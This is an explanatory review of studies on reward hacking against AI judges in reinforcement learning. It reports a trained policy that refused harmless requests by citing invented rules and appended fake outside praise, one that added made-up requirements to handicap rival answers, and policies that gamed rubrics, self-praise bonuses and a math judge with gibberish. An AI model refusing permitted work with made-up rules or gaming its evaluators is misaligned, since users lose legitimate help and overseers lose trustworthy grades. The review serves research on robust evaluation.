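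When policies were trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, their scores from both the training judge and the gold judge rose. The gold judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With a reasoning judge of 1.7 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores eventually declined, though less than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

### What the best policy had learned

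When Liu and colleagues read the responses behind these apparently successful results, they found that the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to refuse harmless requests. It justified each refusal by making up a rule against that particular request. After marking its response as finished, it added what looked like an outside assessment praising the refusal. All 100 responses the researchers inspected followed this strategy.

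In one case, a user asked for an essay about habits that lead to success. In its chain of thought, gpt-oss-120b repeated the response's claim that a rule forbade such essays, concluded that refusing was correct, and gave the response 9 out of 9. The judge's instructions contained no such rule. They did tell it to give very low scores to responses crafted to win a high score, but it did not identify this response as one. Even after Liu and colleagues added warnings about this specific strategy, the judge failed to detect it.

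The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each model's responses with those of a baseline model, which has a score of 50% by definition. The scores below include a correction for length and formatting.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained against a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
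| Llama-3.1-8B, trained against a pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

On this evidence, a small model that had learned to refuse writing tasks was a better creative writer than DeepSeek-R1.

The other Llama policy in the table learned a different trick, adding requirements to the user's request that only its own response met. Its training judge compared pairs of responses, which can protect a judge but here let the policy make the competing response look worse. The judge agreed with the gold judge on 94.8% of pairs, compared with 90.0% for a non-reasoning version.

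In an example published by Liu and colleagues, a user wanted a script that takes screenshots from a video. On hard prompts, GPT-4.1 has to write its own answer before it judges. Here, its answer followed the invented requirements and reproduced the policy's script, and GPT-4.1 then marked down the other response for ignoring those requirements. This is anchoring in the strict sense, but it is only one published case. In Zhou's experiments, wrong responses rarely influenced the judge's own answer, but those responses contained no attempt to change the question.

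### Did the small judges inherit a blind spot?

There are two plausible reasons why a trick learned against a small judge also fooled the gold judge. The small judge may have copied the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a trick that exploited them worked on both. Or the reasoning judges may have been harder to fool, so the policy had to find a trick that would work on most judges.

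Liu and colleagues trained several other judges that help distinguish between these explanations. In the table, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | How the gold judge scored the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Fell severely |
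| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.72 | Fell in a similar way |
| 4B, reasoning, rewarded for scores only | 85.10 | Fell in a similar way |
| 8B, reasoning, rewarded for scores only | 85.99 | Fell in a similar way |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.94 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.34 | Rose to a high level |

Two of the judges reasoned before scoring but never saw the gold judge's chains of thought. They learned only from the reward for matching its scores. Policies trained against them did as badly as those trained against non-reasoning judges, so reasoning before scoring was not enough to produce better policies. Among the 4-billion-parameter judges, those that had copied the gold judge's reasoning and those that had not differed by less than one point in their agreement with its scores. Yet the gold judge's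 scores for policies trained against these two kinds of judge moved in opposite directions.

The rubrics, which list what a good response to each instruction should contain, did not have the same effect as the reasoning. With them, the 14-billion-parameter judge had the highest agreement in the table, but the policies trained against it still exploited it.

These comparisons favour the idea of an inherited blind spot. A judge that has learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b will probably make many of the same mistakes. However, the strategies also fooled GPT-4.1, which the small judges were not trained to imitate. Several models must therefore share part of the weakness, although GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b may have similar weaknesses because OpenAI developed both. A more direct test would check whether the same individual responses fool both the copied judges and the gold judge.

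Liu and colleagues also varied how long the 8-billion-parameter judge reasoned. Its agreement with the gold judge was 79.88 when its chains of thought averaged 43 tokens, 85.99 at 200 tokens and 89.34 at 982 tokens. Scores from the gold judge fell most for policies trained against the judge with the shortest reasoning, and were highest on average for those trained against the judge with the longest. But the gold judge also gave top marks to a policy that refused to do its task, so these results do not mean that longer reasoning made the 8-billion-parameter judge harder to mislead.

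Human ratings, which the study lacks, could have established whether the slow rise in the first several hundred steps was a real improvement that the refusals later replaced. They might also have shown what the two Qwen policies learned, since neither did as well as the Llama policy on Arena-Hard.

The gold judge took a false premise from the response and reasoned correctly from it, much as a judge does when it follows a flawed derivation. A judge that follows the coat argument makes the same kind of mistake, but anyone can check that argument by working out the price. The refusing policy made up a rule about what the user was allowed to ask, and nothing in the task could confirm or refute it. To catch the error, the judge needed to notice that the rule appeared only in the response it was grading. Teaching a judge to check each step of a calculation would not necessarily teach it to notice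 this.

### Rubrics and a panel of stronger judges

Asking the judge more specific questions is one way to make it harder to persuade. In rubric-based training, each instruction comes with a list of criteria, such as whether a medical answer names at least three symptoms. The judge decides which criteria the response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) used such rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. Each subject had two training runs, one with GPT-4o mini as the judge and one with gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the model's responses with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. Before training, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones, while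 gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. With GPT-4o mini as the medical judge, the share rose by about 25 percentage points whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

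Training against the weaker judge still improved the medical policy. The panel's average score for it rose from 0.25 to 0.38, then slipped to 0.36. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, it improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain. The policy trained against gpt-oss-120b reached 0.319 and kept almost all of its improvement.

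Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 53,447 of the wrongly credited criteria, which fell into three groups of similar size. In 36.0%, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the response did not state. In the other 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea or general relevance in place of the specific point. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but in nearly the same proportions. DeepSeek-R1 also gave credit for unstated content when it excused the gap in the bike-trip solution.

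Both training judges had to write an explanation before each verdict, so the study compares a weaker reasoning judge with a stronger one and does not test whether reasoning helps. The panel is also an imperfect standard. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and scientific experts on a separate set of responses, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, while GPT-4o mini agreed less often. Some of the credits that the panel rejected may therefore have been right, particularly in the gpt-oss-120b runs.

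Liu and colleagues' policy thoroughly fooled gpt-oss-120b, yet the same model held up well in these runs. The rubrics may explain the difference, since a refusal contains few of the specific facts the criteria require. Shorter training may also matter. The 7-billion-parameter runs ended at about 475 steps, whereas the gold judge's scores for Liu and colleagues' policies rose sharply only after 700 or more. Steps in the two studies aren't equivalent, but with longer training the policy might still have learned to fool the judge.

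### A better judge with an incomplete rubric

Even with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the trained medical policy was worse in other ways. Three panel models given the rubrics preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

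The rubrics seem to be a large part of the cause. About 90% of their weight rewarded a response for containing something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. The policy's responses nearly tripled in length and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. Even a judge that applied such a rubric perfectly would have rewarded many of these responses.

The instructions in the comparison without rubrics may partly explain how strongly the judges preferred the original model. The judges had to count false claims and score a long response with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. These instructions are reasonable for medical advice, but they favour the original model's shorter responses.

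Stronger judges narrowed this gap too. Training against GPT-4o mini lowered overall quality, measured without the rubrics, by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. Training against gpt-oss-120b lowered it by 0.95 and 0.31.

### Rewarding self-praise on purpose

The refusing policy combined several tricks, so its success doesn't show how much the self-praise contributed. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied self-praise separately by adding a preference for it to the reward. (A different group built THEATER.) They list self-certification, in which a response includes claims about its own high quality, among the known biases of AI judges.

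The researchers trained a model with a reward that added 0.5 to an ordinary rubric score whenever a second judge found the chosen feature in a response. The features were particular words, a blessing, a particular format and explicit self-praise. The researchers recorded the rubric score and the bonus separately, so they could see when the total reward rose but the rubric score did not. They tested each feature on instruction-following and medical questions, with Qwen3-4B as the policy and Qwen3.5-27B as both judges.

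The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. It took longest to discover self-praise, at about step 478 for instruction-following and step 460 for medicine, compared with about steps 116 and 91 for particular words. Wang and colleagues suggest that a policy finds a feature sooner when good responses already tend to contain it. Early in training, self-praise was more common in poor responses, so the ordinary reward discouraged it until the policy learned that the bonus was worth more.

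Self-praise then did more damage than any other feature.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained without a bonus | Trained with the self-praise bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (instruction-following) | 31.7 | 33.3 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 42.8 | 47.4 | 36.1 |

On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares responses, the self-praising instruction model scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge can favor such habits. But the self-praising medical model did worse on the same benchmark, so this is only a possibility.

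The experiment shows that a policy may need several hundred steps to find a weakness and can then exploit it quickly. If these two runs had stopped at step 400, the self-praise bonus would have looked harmless. The experiment cannot show how often ordinary judges reward self-praise, because the researchers guaranteed that theirs would.

### When the reasoning judge was easier to exploit

*From Accuracy to Robustness* reports nearly the opposite of Liu and colleagues' result. The paper studied mathematics problems with known answers. A program checked each response first, and only the responses it rejected went to an AI judge. One judge was a small DeepSeek reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned a second copy to judge more accurately, which raised its true positive rate on a fixed test from 49% to 62% without reducing precision.

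The fine-tuned copy was the worse source of reward, and the policy trained with it learned to submit empty symbols and gibberish. After about 450 training steps, the copy began giving the policy much higher rewards, while GPT-4o, which graded samples of the same responses as an outside check, gave lower scores. The best version of the policy averaged 55.6% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% when the original, less accurate judge supplied the reward.

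The researchers also trained a policy against xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without reasoning. xVerify-3B's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, and the policy kept improving. *From Accuracy to Robustness* attributes this partly to xVerify-3B's lack of a chain of thought, because a chain of thought gives a misleading response more text to influence. One of the paper's tests used responses that open by assuring the judge that the answer is correct. The fine-tuned reasoning judge accepted 35.0% of these, and xVerify-3B accepted 0.2%.

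However, xVerify-3B is twice the size of the fine-tuned judge and was trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate reasoning. A third judge, which does reason, is a somewhat better comparison. On the fixed test it was as precise as xVerify-3B and had a higher true positive rate, but it accepted 22.1% of the same misleading responses. Greater accuracy alone is therefore less likely to explain why xVerify-3B resisted them.

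The reference answer probably explains much of the conflict with Liu and colleagues' study, where policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size. As in the comparisons of short and long verdicts, a judge with a reference has less to gain from reasoning. A judge of essays has nothing to compare the response with, so a quick score depends more on how good the response looks. Reasoning may help such a judge, but the judge can also accept a false claim about the task while reasoning.

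### Why benchmark accuracy is a poor guide

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set partly predicts how well it trains a policy. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Above that level, the relationship is much weaker. xVerify was far more accurate than a rule-based checker on a fixed test but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. In another study, a judge trained better policies than specialised reward models that had outscored it on a benchmark.

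The benchmark usually lacks the most damaging responses, because no model had a reason to write them before training began. Ordinary models seldom refuse to write an essay by citing an invented rule, so a judge can agree closely with a trusted standard without being tested on such a refusal. The standard can also have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with gpt-oss-120b, which gave these refusals 9 out of 9, so a small judge that did the same would have agreed with it perfectly on them.

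The policy must also be able to find the judge's weakness. The original DeepSeek judge accepted 21.7% of the responses that vouched for their own answers, yet the policy trained against it never exploited this weakness. *From Accuracy to Robustness* suggests that the policy was too weak to do so. If so, a stronger policy might have succeeded against the same judge.

Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring a judge's false positive and false negative rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training. For open-ended tasks, this requires an outside standard that does not share the judge's weaknesses.
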